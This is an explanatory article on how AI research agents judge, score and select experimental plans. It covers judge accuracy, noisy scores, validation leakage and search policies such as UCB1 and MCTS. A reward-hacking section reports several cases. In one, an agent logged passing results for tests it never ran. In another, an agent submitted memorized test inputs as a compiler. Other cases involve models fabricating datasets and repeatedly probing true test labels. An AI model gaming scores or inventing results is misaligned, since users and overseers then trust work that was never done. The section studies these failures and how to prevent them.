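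More reasoning improved the predictions of the three strongest models. For Opus 5.5, R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest. The highest achievable R² is unknown because Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of the variation that the models failed to predict may be random differences between training runs.

### What an imperfect ranking is worth

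A judge that explains half of the variation can still be very useful. Let g be an idea's actual gain and p its predicted gain. Measure both from the average idea and scale them to a standard deviation of 1. If both follow a bell curve and their correlation is √R², then

g = √R² · p + √(1 − R²) · ε

where ε is the part of the gain that the prediction misses. The agent runs the idea with the highest p. Among ten ideas, the highest p averages 1.54, and ε averages zero because the agent did not select on it. With an R² of 0.49, the expected gain is therefore 0.7 × 1.54 = 1.08 standard deviations. A perfect judge would get 1.54 and a random pick would get 0.

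Bansal and colleagues give the rule that the top-ranked idea achieves on average √R² times the best idea's gain. The table applies this rule to different numbers of ideas.

| Ideas to choose from | Perfect judge | R² = 0.49 | R² = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 1.74 | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The stronger judge has a higher expected gain with ten ideas than the weaker one has with a hundred. The table also shows how many runs a judge can save. An agent without a judge could run four random ideas and keep the best, for an expected gain of 1.03. Ranking ten ideas with an R² of 0.49 and running only the top one does slightly better, so the judge saves about three of the four runs.

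Several things could make the real benefit smaller. The gains are measured from the average idea, which may make the program worse. If the average idea lowers the score by half a standard deviation, the expected improvement from the chosen idea is 0.58 standard deviations, not 1.08. Most changes in Bansal and colleagues' data are also close to zero and a few are very large, so a bell curve does not fit them well. Most importantly, half of their prompts asked for harmful ideas, while every idea in a working loop is meant to help, which probably makes the ideas harder to tell apart.

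### Ranking inside a running agent

Foster and colleagues measured the benefit in a complete agent by adding their judge, which they call a research preference model, to AIRA-dojo. They ran the agent ten times on each of 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours on one GPU per run. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidates and ran the winner of the knockout tournament. Qwen3.6-27B both wrote and judged the candidates, so the improvement did not come from using a stronger model as the judge. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the worst score any agent obtained and 1 is the best published result.

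| How the agent chose among its candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Judge reads the plans, the code and earlier results | 0.711 |
| Judge also sees small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Oracle: run every candidate, keep the best validation score | 0.748 |
| Oracle: run every candidate, keep the best test score | 0.759 |

In the version with pilot experiments, an agent gets about five minutes on the GPU to test reduced forms of the candidates before the judge decides, for example by training for fewer rounds or on part of the data. Foster and colleagues found that this agent tended to stop early, so they say in its prompt that it has 45 minutes. After each experiment, another model either suggests the most informative experiment to run next or ends the trial.

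These pilots use part of the 24 hours, so this version makes slower progress at first. It still reached the score the unranked agent finished with in 15.5 hours, while the version that only reads took 14.9 hours. The advantage is modest for any single run. On a randomly chosen task, a random run with ranking beats a random run without it about 59 percent of the time. The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval is barely above 50 percent for both versions.

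Foster and colleagues tested how much the pilots improve the judge's accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 pairs. By reading alone, GPT-5 picked the better candidate in 65 percent of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so in 67 percent. When Claude weighed the arguments of all three, accuracy rose to 69 percent. Five minutes of pilot experiments raised GPT-5's accuracy to 79 percent, half an hour raised it to 83 percent, and four hours to 84 percent. Most of this improvement came from the first five minutes. Pilots on the full data were more reliable than pilots on a sample.

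### What the oracle ceilings imply

An oracle here is a version of the agent that chooses among candidate plans using information a real agent could not get in the time allowed. To build it, Foster and colleagues ran all the candidates at every step and kept the best, but counted only the winner's running time toward the 24-hour limit. The validation oracle uses scores the agent could obtain with enough computing time. The test oracle also uses the hidden test scores.

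The validation oracle, which always picks the candidate with the best validation score, raises the score by 0.064 over random choice. Reading alone achieves 0.027 of this gain, or 42 percent, and reading plus pilots achieves 0.045, or 70 percent. Perfect knowledge of validation scores would therefore add only 0.019 to reading plus pilots, and perfect knowledge of test scores would add only 0.030. Neither would bring the agent to the level of the best published results, which is 1 on this scale. To get closer, the agent would need better candidates, more time or a better choice of which earlier program to build on.

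Both oracles pick the candidate with the best immediate score, but a weaker candidate might be easier to improve later. A judge that identified such candidates could in principle exceed these ceilings, and Foster and colleagues prompt their judge to consider long-term potential. A stronger model writing the candidates would also raise the ceilings, because the best of the 15 would be better.

### How judgment weakens late in a run

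The agents in the studies above make decisions at many stages of a run, and an average over all those decisions can hide a decline later in the run. Ji and Ding looked for such a decline in the public AutoSOTA logs, in which helpful changes become rarer and smaller as a run continues. They built 366 pairs of proposed changes from 39 tasks. In 296 pairs, both changes started from the same accepted program, but only one helped. In the other 70, both helped, and the judge had to pick the one with the larger gain.

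The logs did not contain a hypothesis for every change, so a separate model wrote one without knowing the result. Three models judged the 296 pairs under strict consensus. Without any record of earlier attempts, their selective accuracy was 79.5 percent.

Selective accuracy fell from 82.8 percent early in the process to 56.9 percent, not much better than chance, once the program contained three or more successful changes. Coverage rose from 76 to 85 percent over the same range, so the judges reached verdicts more often when their verdicts were least reliable. Ji and Ding call this the confidence cliff. Checking whether a judge's verdicts agree across the two presentation orders is therefore a poor way for a working agent to detect unreliable verdicts, since a judge can give the same wrong answer in both orders.

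The cause is uncertain because the later pairs may be harder. Another plausible reason is that the judge relies on general knowledge about what usually helps. That knowledge is less useful once the program contains the usual improvements, and the results of earlier attempts on the same task then matter more.

Ji and Ding therefore gave the judges different kinds of records. Their own method, Rehearse, converts the description of each change into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then retrieves every earlier attempt on the task whose description is similar enough to the candidate's to pass a fixed threshold. The judge sees one line per attempt, giving the change and whether it worked. In the table, the full history is modeled on AIDE and the written reflections are modeled on Reflexion.

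| Record of earlier attempts | Selective accuracy, all pairs | Coverage, late pairs | Selective accuracy, late pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 85% | 56.9% |
| Full history | 82.0% | 80% | 70.8% |
| Written reflections | 81.0% | 90% | 74.1% |
| Summary by a language model | 81.9% | 78% | 80.9% |
| Similar attempts only (Rehearse) | 82.3% | 77% | 83.5% |

Across all pairs, the judge is almost equally accurate with all four kinds of record, and the differences appear only late. The full history contains everything that Rehearse shows the judge, plus attempts that have little to do with the candidate, and this extra material lowers late accuracy by almost 13 points. Rehearse's lead over a summary is much smaller, but Rehearse has the practical advantage of not needing another language model call at each step to write the summary.

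Out of 100 late pairs, a judge without a record gives about 48 correct verdicts, 37 wrong ones and 15 abstentions. With Rehearse, it gives about 64 correct verdicts, 13 wrong ones and 23 abstentions. Accuracy also rose from 63.4 to 82.5 percent on the late pairs where both judges reached a verdict, so the improvement does not come just from avoiding hard cases.

Giving the judge more explanation can make it less accurate. When Ji and Ding added the recorded reason for each failure, late accuracy fell from 83.5 to 80.6 percent, and on the pairs that came with such a reason it was only 54.8 percent. A recorded reason is often a guess made after one run, and it may not apply to a similar change made later. However, leaving out either the successes or the failures also lowered accuracy.

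The live test used Karpathy's nanochat task with 30 minutes per experiment. Each version of the loop ran 100 experiments, and Ji and Ding repeated this five times:

| Version of the loop | Improvement in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Write one proposal and run it | 7.1% |
| Write five and run the first | 6.9% |
| Write five and run the judge's choice | 8.4% |
| Write five and run the judge's choice, with similar attempts on record | 10.7% |

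Running the judge's choice of five proposals instead of the first one added 1.5 percentage points, and the record added another 2.3. Choosing among five proposals helped early, partly because the wider pool led the agent sooner to a smaller batch size, which gave the largest single improvement in these runs. The record helped more later, when the ordinary loop had nearly stopped improving.

The complete method also beat the ordinary loop on two other tasks. It raised an image classifier's accuracy by 2.85 percent, compared with 2.10 percent for the ordinary loop, and reduced a forecasting model's error by 54.0 percent, compared with 40.1 percent. Ji and Ding compare loops with the same number of training runs and do not count the 20 calls to the judge at each step. Those calls add little time to a 30-minute training run, but they could take more time than they save on a task where a run takes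 only a few seconds.

### Why accuracy on pairs can mislead

A judge can do well on pairs and still choose badly from a larger pool. Zheng and colleagues asked a judge to rank two to five programs at once. It put the best program first in 61.3 percent of cases with two programs (random choice would give 50 percent), 43.4 percent with three (33 percent), 35.0 percent with four (25 percent) and 31.1 percent with five (20 percent).

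Measured accuracy also depends on how the test pairs were chosen. Zheng and colleagues discarded ambiguous pairs, and Foster and colleagues discarded near-ties. Most of Ji and Ding's pairs contain one change that worked and one that did not. When both changes had worked, selective accuracy without a record was only 67.4 percent. The last rounds of a tournament are mostly close comparisons like these, so accuracy on clear pairs overstates how often the judge will find the best plan. Because the three studies chose their pairs differently, their figures of 61.5, 67 and 79.5 percent do not show which judge is best.

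A further problem arises when researchers calculate one figure across many tasks. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied 5,000 prompts to chatbots with four candidate answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which looks respectable. To measure the judge's usefulness for choosing an answer, Landesberg calculated

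recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

where each term is the average quality of the chosen answers. Recovery was only 21 percent.

Some prompts lead to good answers from every model and others lead to poor ones. A judge whose scores reflect this difference will have a high overall correlation, even if they don't identify the best of four answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg removed the differences between prompts, the correlation fell to 0.27. Using that value for √R², the bell-curve rule predicts a recovery of 27 percent, which is closer to the observed recovery than the 47 percent predicted from the overall correlation. Ties account for some of the remaining loss, because the judge gave identical scores to two thirds of the pairs, and the choice among tied answers is random.

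The same error could easily occur in a study of research agents. A judge might learn that changes to an untuned program usually help and changes to a well-tuned one usually don't. It would then predict results well across a set of experiments but be unable to tell which of two changes to the same program is better. Ji and Ding avoid this in their main test by comparing two changes to the same program. Bansal and colleagues pool ideas that start from different programs, which is another reason to treat the expected gain of 1.08 as optimistic.

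Pairwise judging does not reliably solve the problem. Landesberg found that when there were two answers, comparing them directly instead of scoring them separately raised recovery from 21 to 61 percent. This was largely because ties fell from 60 to 4 percent of pairs, though the judge could still call a tie. With four answers, comparing every pair did worse than separate scoring, lowering recovery from 26 to 12 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and from 80 to 69 percent for GPT-5. The four-answer tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, and all of Landesberg's main data concern chatbot answers rather than experiments. The results are still a good reason to test a judge on pools of the size the agent will use.

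After their runs had finished, Foster and colleagues compared the chosen candidate's score at each step with the average score of all the candidates. Runs in which the chosen candidates had a larger average advantage tended to end with a higher final score, with a correlation of 0.55. Measuring this advantage requires running the rejected candidates too, which ranking is supposed to avoid, so it is practical only for a sample of decisions.

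## How a plan is run and scored, and how scores mislead

Once the agent has chosen a plan, the scaffold runs it and records a score, which determines whether the plan becomes the new incumbent. But a bug or a lucky run can make the score too high, and agents sometimes find ways to raise it without doing the task any better.

### From program to score

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes each step for the agent of the same name, Meta's successor to AIRA-dojo. Eight workers, each a language model with its own GPU, develop programs at the same time. Each worker runs its code in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software, where it can install whatever it needs. If one container crashes, the other workers carry on.

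In the bicycle-hire task, a worker might receive an earlier program and change it to train on the logarithm of hires. If the new version crashes, the worker reads the error message and repairs the code before submitting it, so the crash delays the attempt but doesn't end it. Being able to test and revise within an attempt helped most early on. After three hours, AIRA2 ranked 5.5 percentile points higher among human competitors than a version whose model could reply only once per attempt. After 72 hours, the lead had shrunk to 2.3 points.

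Every run needs a limit, because a training job could otherwise occupy its GPU indefinitely. AIRA2 stops each execution after nine hours. The choice of limit also affects which agents score well. AIRA2 reached the 71.8th percentile after 24 hours with eight GPUs but the 56.8th with one, so an equal time limit favors the agent with more hardware. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* instead sets a budget in dollars, which covers both the model's tokens and the cost of running its programs.

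The outer loop in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* gives no grade to a plan that still fails after all repairs, so that plan cannot become the incumbent. On the benchmark that Foster and colleagues used, a failed final submission counts as 0 in the agent's average.

If the program runs, the scaffold has to find the score. Many agents' programs calculate and print it themselves, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that scaffolds often miss the number or extract the wrong one. A language model reading the output instead copes better with an unexpected format but can also make mistakes. In AIRA2, the worker submits its program, and the scaffold runs it in a separate container and computes the score rather than relying on the worker's own figure.

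Finally, the loop compares the new score with the incumbent's. Under the simplest rule, even a tiny gain is enough for acceptance.

### Which evaluators to trust

Evaluators differ in how much a good score proves. The table lists the main kinds, roughly from the most reliable to the least.

| Evaluator | What a good score shows | How a bad result can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step of a proof follows from fixed rules | The formal statement differs from the intended theorem |
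| Test suite | The program gives the right output for the tested inputs | It fails on other inputs |
| Metric on held-out data | The program does well on a sample of cases | The result is lucky, or the data contain a flaw |
| Model acting as judge | The result looks like good work to the judge | The judge is lenient or biased |
| The agent's own confidence | The agent sees no remaining problem | The agent repeats its mistake when it checks |

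The order is only a rule of thumb. A test suite that covers a tenth of what a program should do may be less informative than a careful judge.

Loops need judges for work that no program can score directly, such as scientific papers, and the result can depend heavily on which judge is used. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), four AI reviewers assessed papers by the same writing agent. One accepted 5 percent of them and another accepted 86 percent.

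Companies can also use feedback from customers and experts, though it is slow and expensive to collect. In *Most "self-improving" AI agents don't actually improve*, the blogger loadbearingtech looked at nine loops in commercial use and found only two with a documented evaluator grounded in real-world data. In one of those two, an agent drafts tax returns. Engineers asked accountants to explain every field where they disagreed with the agent, and the share of drafts that were at least 75 percent correct rose from about a quarter to 86 percent in six weeks.

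### An agent that grades its own answers

*AREX*, a July 2026 paper from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, describes an agent that relies on its own confidence. The agent answers questions that require long web searches, such as which scientist was born in a certain decade, changed fields and later won a particular prize. Finding someone who fits all three clues can take hundreds of steps, but checking a proposed name against them is much easier.

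An inner loop searches the web and returns an answer, the supporting evidence and a confidence score *s* from 0 to 100. An outer loop then compares *s* with a threshold τ:

- accept the answer if *s* ≥ τ
- refine it if *s* < τ and the search has produced useful findings
- restart from the original question if *s* < τ and it has not

To refine an answer, AREX keeps the evidence it rates as reliable and turns the open problems into a new search task. When it restarts, it discards everything. It runs the outer loop at most five times, and if no answer reaches the threshold, it returns the one with the highest confidence.

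On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the outer loop raised accuracy from 71.4 to 82.5 percent. Part of this gain may come simply from more searching, because every rejected answer leads to another round. But the confidence scores do help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. 95.9 percent of the correct final answers scored 90 or more, while 55.2 percent of the wrong ones scored below 60.

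Out of 1,000 questions, AREX answers 825 correctly and 175 incorrectly, and about 78 of the wrong answers have a confidence of 60 or more. If those 78 all scored at least 90, they would make up 9 percent of the answers in that range, and nothing in the loop would distinguish them from the correct ones.

AREX has no outside check while it works, but its developers used one in training, when they rewarded it for correct results on questions with known answers. Its confidence may therefore be less reliable on questions unlike those in the training set. *AREX* calls the process recursive self-improvement, although only the answer improves and the model and scaffold stay the same throughout.

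### Lucky scores

Even a good metric usually contains noise. Training starts from random weights, for example, so two runs of the same program give slightly different results. If a program's true value is μ, one run gives the score

s = μ + σε

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ε is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If ε follows a bell curve, the highest of 20 independent draws averages 1.87. So among 20 equally good candidates, the best observed score lies on average 1.87 noise standard deviations above the truth.

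Suppose 20 programs each classify 80 percent of images correctly on average, and noise in their scores has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest score will be about 81.9 percent. An agent that picks the program with that score will report a gain of almost two points, though the program is no better than the others. If the agent ran it a second time, the expected score would be 80 percent.

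A loop that keeps every apparent improvement will also accept changes that do nothing. If all candidates are equally good, the second has a one in two chance of being the best so far, the third a one in three chance, and so on. Over 20 candidates, this gives

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 2.6

false acceptances on average. Over 83 candidates it gives about four. Karpathy's chart of 83 experiments had 14 kept changes, so luck is unlikely to explain most of them, but it could explain a few.

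When the current best program got a lucky score, the loop also rejects real improvements. In the image example, a new program that is truly one point better than the rest has about a one in five chance of beating the score of 81.9. This matters most late in a run, when real gains tend to be small.

Averaging *n* runs reduces the noise to σ/√n. With four runs per program, the noise in the example falls from 1 point to 0.5, and the best of the 20 equally good programs averages 80.9 percent. A program that is truly one point better now beats it about 55 percent of the time. This takes 80 runs instead of 20, but the agent can avoid most of the extra runs by rerunning only the programs that seem to beat the incumbent.

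Repeating runs reduces only the noise that varies between them. The validation examples may happen to be easy for a particular program, and that advantage is the same in every run. With 1,000 validation examples and a true accuracy of 80 percent, the choice of examples alone gives the measured accuracy a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A larger validation set reduces this error. Comparing all programs on the same examples also helps, because an easy set tends to raise every score.

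Another option is to rank candidates by a cautious estimate instead of the observed score. Iacob and colleagues use

BB = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

where S and F are the candidate's numbers of successes and failures. The Beta distribution describes which success rates are plausible given those results. A candidate that has passed its only test gets 0.22, and one that has passed 18 of 20 gets 0.73. Ranked by the raw pass rate, the barely tested candidate would come first.

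### The gap between validation and test scores

In a machine-learning competition, an agent chooses its final program by a validation score, but its rank depends on hidden test data. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) introduced AIRA-dojo, whose medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if it had picked the program with the best test score from each run. In longer runs, its test results began to get worse.

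Researchers first blamed misleading scores on overfitting, meaning that the programs become tuned to the particular validation examples. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected noise instead. Agents like AIRA-dojo choose their own validation data and report their own scores, so a program can rank first because the agent that wrote it happened to pick an easy split.

AIRA2 was a way to test this. Before the search begins, the scaffold divides the labeled data once and uses the same division for every program:

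- 80 percent for training, which the workers can see
- 10 percent for scoring programs during the search
- 10 percent for choosing the final program

The workers have no access to the labels in the last two parts and receive only their score on the search set. The final choice uses data that had no influence on the search.

With this hidden, consistent evaluation, AIRA2 reached the 71.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 76.0th after 72. When the workers scored themselves, the figures were 56.8 and 56.3, so two more days of computing did not help. The gaps are 15.0 and 19.7 points, although the paper's text gives slightly smaller gains from the new evaluation, 13.0 and 18.4. After 24 hours, AIRA2 was only about 4 points below an oracle that chose by test score.

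Test results kept improving as the search continued, even when Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose the final program by its score on the search set. Choosing by the untouched set instead made little difference. Overfitting to the search set should have made test results worse, so this is good evidence that memorized validation data did not cause the earlier decline. It is less clear how much each part of the new evaluation helped, because AIRA2 fixed the data split, hid the labels and took scoring away from the workers all at once. In one case of self-scoring, a bug in the evaluation code produced perfect validation scores for any data, which stopped all further progress.

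Foster and colleagues used the same protocol in their ranking experiments. Their oracle that selected by validation score finished only 0.011 below the one that selected by test score, so validation scores were a good guide there too.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, also found little overfitting in ordinary use. Their Claude-based agents developed models for eight datasets. In one experiment, the agent was told only whether each new model beat the best one so far, and it did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores.

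This one-bit feedback also limits how misleading a validation score can be. Suppose an agent submits at most T models. By the time it reaches its *j*th best-so-far model, counting the first submission, all it has learned from the validation data is which submissions were improvements. The number of possible patterns is

N_j = (T − 1 choose j − 1)

With *n* validation examples, the gap between validation accuracy and true accuracy is then at most

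√(ln(2N_j / δ_j) / 2n)

except with a small probability δ_j. For 50 submissions, 5,000 examples and 95 percent confidence across seven improvements, the limit is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. It grows slowly because of the logarithm, even though there are 14 million possible patterns by the seventh.

In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues had a model describe the agent's best method in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A new agent received this prompt and the training data, but not the validation data or the original code, and largely matched the original performance. A description that short can hold little information about quirks of the validation examples, which suggests that the methods were good in general.

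The result changed when the agents had direct access to the validation data and were told to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on fresh data, and new agents could not reproduce the advantage from a short prompt. So how much an agent can see and what it is told to do may matter more than how often it reuses the data.

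### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. In an early example, one of the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing agent from the first section, wrote a log showing passing results for tests it had never run.

Sometimes the loop itself gives an agent a way to improve its score without improving its algorithm. In the first experiment of *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), on recordings of Quran recitation, the failure report contained the expected answers. An agent could lower its error by copying them into its program, and the score would not show whether it had done this or found a better algorithm. For the second experiment, the researchers removed the answers from the report and scored the final programs on cases the agents had never seen.

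Agents don't take every such opportunity. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes agents with a tool that scored their work against the true test labels. The study flagged a run if the agent used the tool at least five times and at least half of the repeat checks came after it had edited files without rerunning any code. It flagged 210 of 4,800 runs (4.4 percent). Most were on an astronomy task, estimating redshifts, where one agent checked its score 111 times. The rate was at most 1.5 percent on a set of questions where agents could have found the right answers by changing one answer at a time and checking the score.

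Larger programs leave more room for a misleading score. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. For a database, a visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in one query. The measure is

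Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Δ, the gap between their visible and hidden test pass rates, varied widely and tended to be larger on longer tasks. The 90th percentile of Δ rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code length. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 above 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Length is only a rough predictor of Δ, with an R² of 0.21.

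More search did not close the gap. In several settings it grew as the agents kept working, since they could add a separate fix for each visible test without making the parts fit together. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points whether it used AIDE's search, autoresearch's rule of keeping the best version, or a simple chain of edits.

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent clearly cheated by submitting a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs as its "compiler". But an agent that tries to build a working database and fails to connect its features also gets a positive gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which could reflect a lack of skill as easily as a tendency to cheat. In either case, a user who sees only the visible score will think the program is better than it is.

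In research, an agent can also invent the data. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven models on 33 tasks that no one could complete honestly. In one, the data file contained column names but no measurements. Claude 4.6 Sonnet should have stopped and explained the problem, but it reported loading 2,400 rows, calculated vibration and temperature statistics for machines that did not exist, and wrote a maintenance schedule.

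Human annotators found explicit misconduct in 36 of 231 runs, or 15.6 percent. The paper's headline figure of 34.2 percent also includes work that was flawed but not dishonest. None of the models improperly looked at test data, so they seem to have learned some rules of research better than others.

Yang and colleagues then repeated the missing-data tasks with and without instructions that forbade the agent to stop, ask questions or report failure:

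| Outcome in 63 runs | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task with synthetic data | 36 | 35 |
| Fabricated data without saying so | 13 | 2 |

Removing the pressure made the agents far more likely to disclose what they had done, but they made up data about as often as before. This matters for overnight loops, whose instructions often tell the agent never to stop. The exact rates are uncertain because only three tasks tested for each type of misconduct, and the researchers who designed the tasks also labeled the results.

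### Protecting the score

The most direct protection is to put the evaluator where the agent cannot change it and to keep the correct answers out of the agent's environment. Autoresearch instructs the agent not to edit prepare.py, but it is safer to make such edits impossible. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested strict written rules for validation on a set of independent attempts. The agent's final choices improved slightly, but the best program it could choose from got worse.

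Hidden labels and outside scoring have drawbacks too. AIRA2 sets aside a fifth of the labeled data that its programs could otherwise use for training. If the hidden data share a flaw with the visible data, a program that exploits the flaw will do well on both. Hidden tests are most useful when they check something the visible ones miss, as in SpecBench.

A private score also leaks information about the private data each time a loop selects by it, because programs that happen to suit that data are more likely to survive. AIRA2 therefore uses its final 10 percent of the data only after the search has ended. When a loop has to check more often, one-bit feedback slows the leak. Private scores also don't remove the tendency to cheat. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* used private scores to select agents, and the rate of reward hacking on separate tasks fell from 55 percent but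 was still 32 percent.

Invented results can look complete and consistent, so reading the agent's report is not enough to catch them. Yang and colleagues had language models look for misconduct in the reports or the full logs, using a checklist for each task, but accuracy stayed below 85 percent. They recommend tracing each claim back to the source data and the code that ran.

### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

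Even if its scores are accurate, a fixed evaluator cannot show which candidate is best once they all pass every test. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, the doctoral student Alex Iacob argues that a fixed test limits how far a self-improving agent can improve. Iacob's team therefore developed the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which improves the evaluators along with the agents. Its name comes from the idea in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too.

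The method divides the search into periods called epochs. For scientific papers, one AI reviewer, which does not change during an epoch, grades all the writing agents. Meanwhile, the system develops rival reviewers and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of real papers with known accept or reject decisions. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current reviewer only if it does better on the anchor.

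The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer. If a lenient reviewer accepted 80 percent of one agent's papers and a strict one accepted 40 percent of another's, those acceptance rates would not show which agent is better. To save money, the system has the new reviewer grade an older agent's stored papers only when the search returns to that agent.

The anchor limits how much worse an evaluator can get by mistake. Let Q be a reviewer's exact score on the anchor. If every estimate of Q is within η of the exact value, choosing the reviewer with the highest estimate guarantees

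Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

If the estimates are accurate to within one percentage point, a replacement can be at most two points worse. This limit holds only on the anchor, so a reviewer could still make new kinds of mistakes on papers unlike those in it.

Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32 percent of the papers in the human dataset and 29 to 31 percent of those by the main AI writers. A comparison search without this method produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. But equal acceptance rates are fair only if the papers are equally good, which the experiment did not establish. The new reviewer was also less accurate than the more lenient comparison reviewer on the human papers, half of which had been accepted.

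The strongest evidence for the method comes from programming, where ordinary tests can check the result. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, an evolved AI code reviewer supplied an additional score during the search. The best coding agent passed 82.1 percent of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 percent when the search used fixed evaluators.

The results for papers and proofs depend more on the judges. At a similar search cost, average acceptance of AI-written papers rose from 21.8 to 38.8 percent, but all four judges were AI systems, and the same method had produced one of them. In mathematics, the best evolved prover scored 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a prover designed by people. Without the grader that had evolved alongside it, the evolved prover lost its lead, scoring 4.03 to the other prover's 4.08.

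The University of Cambridge calls the work preliminary and says longer searches are needed. The method also depends on people to supply an anchor they trust. A loop that keeps selecting reviewers on the same anchor can overfit to those papers, as other loops overfit to validation data, and detecting this would require fresh human judgments.

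## How results decide which plan is developed next

Once a run has a score, the scaffold has to choose the program that the next plan will build on. The rule for this choice is the search policy π. In the notation for AIDE, it picks the earlier program x_b from the history:

x_b = π(x₀, s₀, …, xᵢ₋₁, sᵢ₋₁)

Two policies can make different choices from the same results. Suppose that an agent has written seven programs for the bicycle-hire task, in the order below, and that a higher score is now better.

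| Program | Built on | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | decision trees | 0.70 |
| B | nothing | neural network | 0.62 |
| C | nothing | separate model for each hour | crash |
| A1 | A | logarithm of hires | 0.78 |
| A2 | A | humidity as an input | 0.74 |
| A3 | A1 | deeper trees | 0.77 |
| A4 | A1 | more trees | 0.76 |

Under the keep-or-revert rule, the agent edits A1, the incumbent, and never goes back to the others. A simpler policy, which Zhao and colleagues call linear, continues from the latest version, here A4, and returns the last version it reached.

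AIDE stores all seven programs in a tree. Jiang and colleagues gave it a fixed rule for the next step:

- draft a new program if the tree has fewer than a set number of drafts
- otherwise, repair a broken program if it has not used up its repairs
- otherwise, improve the best working program

If the set number is three, AIDE repairs C next. It then returns to A1, unless the repaired C scores above 0.78. AIDE is still greedy because it only improves the current best program, but the separate drafts give it several starting points.

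In OpenAI's tests on MLE-bench with GPT-4o, AIDE won a medal in 8.7 percent of attempts, compared with 4.4 percent for OpenHands, a general coding agent. The two agents also differ in their prompts and tools, so AIDE's tree search may explain only part of the gap.

### Exploration against exploitation

Keep-or-revert and AIDE both neglect program B. That makes sense if 0.62 is about the best a neural network can do on this task, but B is a first draft, while the decision trees have already had four rounds of changes. Choosing between A1 and B is a choice between exploitation, which means building on what already works, and exploration, which means using a run to learn whether a less tested direction is better.

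UCB1 is a rule for balancing the two. It comes from the study of bandit problems, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. For scores between 0 and 1, the rule picks the option with the highest value of

mean score + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of attempts so far and n is the number of attempts at this option. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as an option gets more attempts and grows slowly while the others get them.

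Branch A has five scores with a mean of 0.75, branch B has one score of 0.62, and branch C has no score yet, so the total number of scores, t, is 6.

- Branch A: 0.75 + √(2 ln 6 / 5) = 0.75 + 0.85 = 1.60
- Branch B: 0.62 + √(2 ln 6 / 1) = 0.62 + 1.89 = 2.51

UCB1 therefore chooses B, despite its lower score. If the next neural network scores 0.80, the agent has found a new best program that a greedy policy would have missed. If every new version of B also scores 0.62, the values change as follows:

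| Attempts in B | Value of A | Value of B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 2.51 | B |
| 2 | 1.63 | 2.01 | B |
| 3 | 1.66 | 1.80 | B |
| 4 | 1.69 | 1.67 | A |

In this case the agent spends three more runs on B before it returns to A. Three runs hardly matter in a search of a thousand runs, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent running one experiment at a time tests only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on demanding tasks.

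Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) applies this kind of rule at every fork of the tree. In the version that Toledo and colleagues built, the scaffold starts at the root and moves to the child v with the highest value of

Q(v) + c √(ln N(u) / N(v))

Here Q(v) is the mean score in the branch that starts at v, N(v) is the number of visits to that branch, and N(u) is the number of visits to the parent u. The constant c controls how much the search explores, and c = √2 gives UCB1. When the scaffold reaches a program with no descendants, it has the model write several new versions, repairs any that crash and scores them. It then updates the averages of all their ancestors with these scores, which can change which branch it picks at each ancestor.

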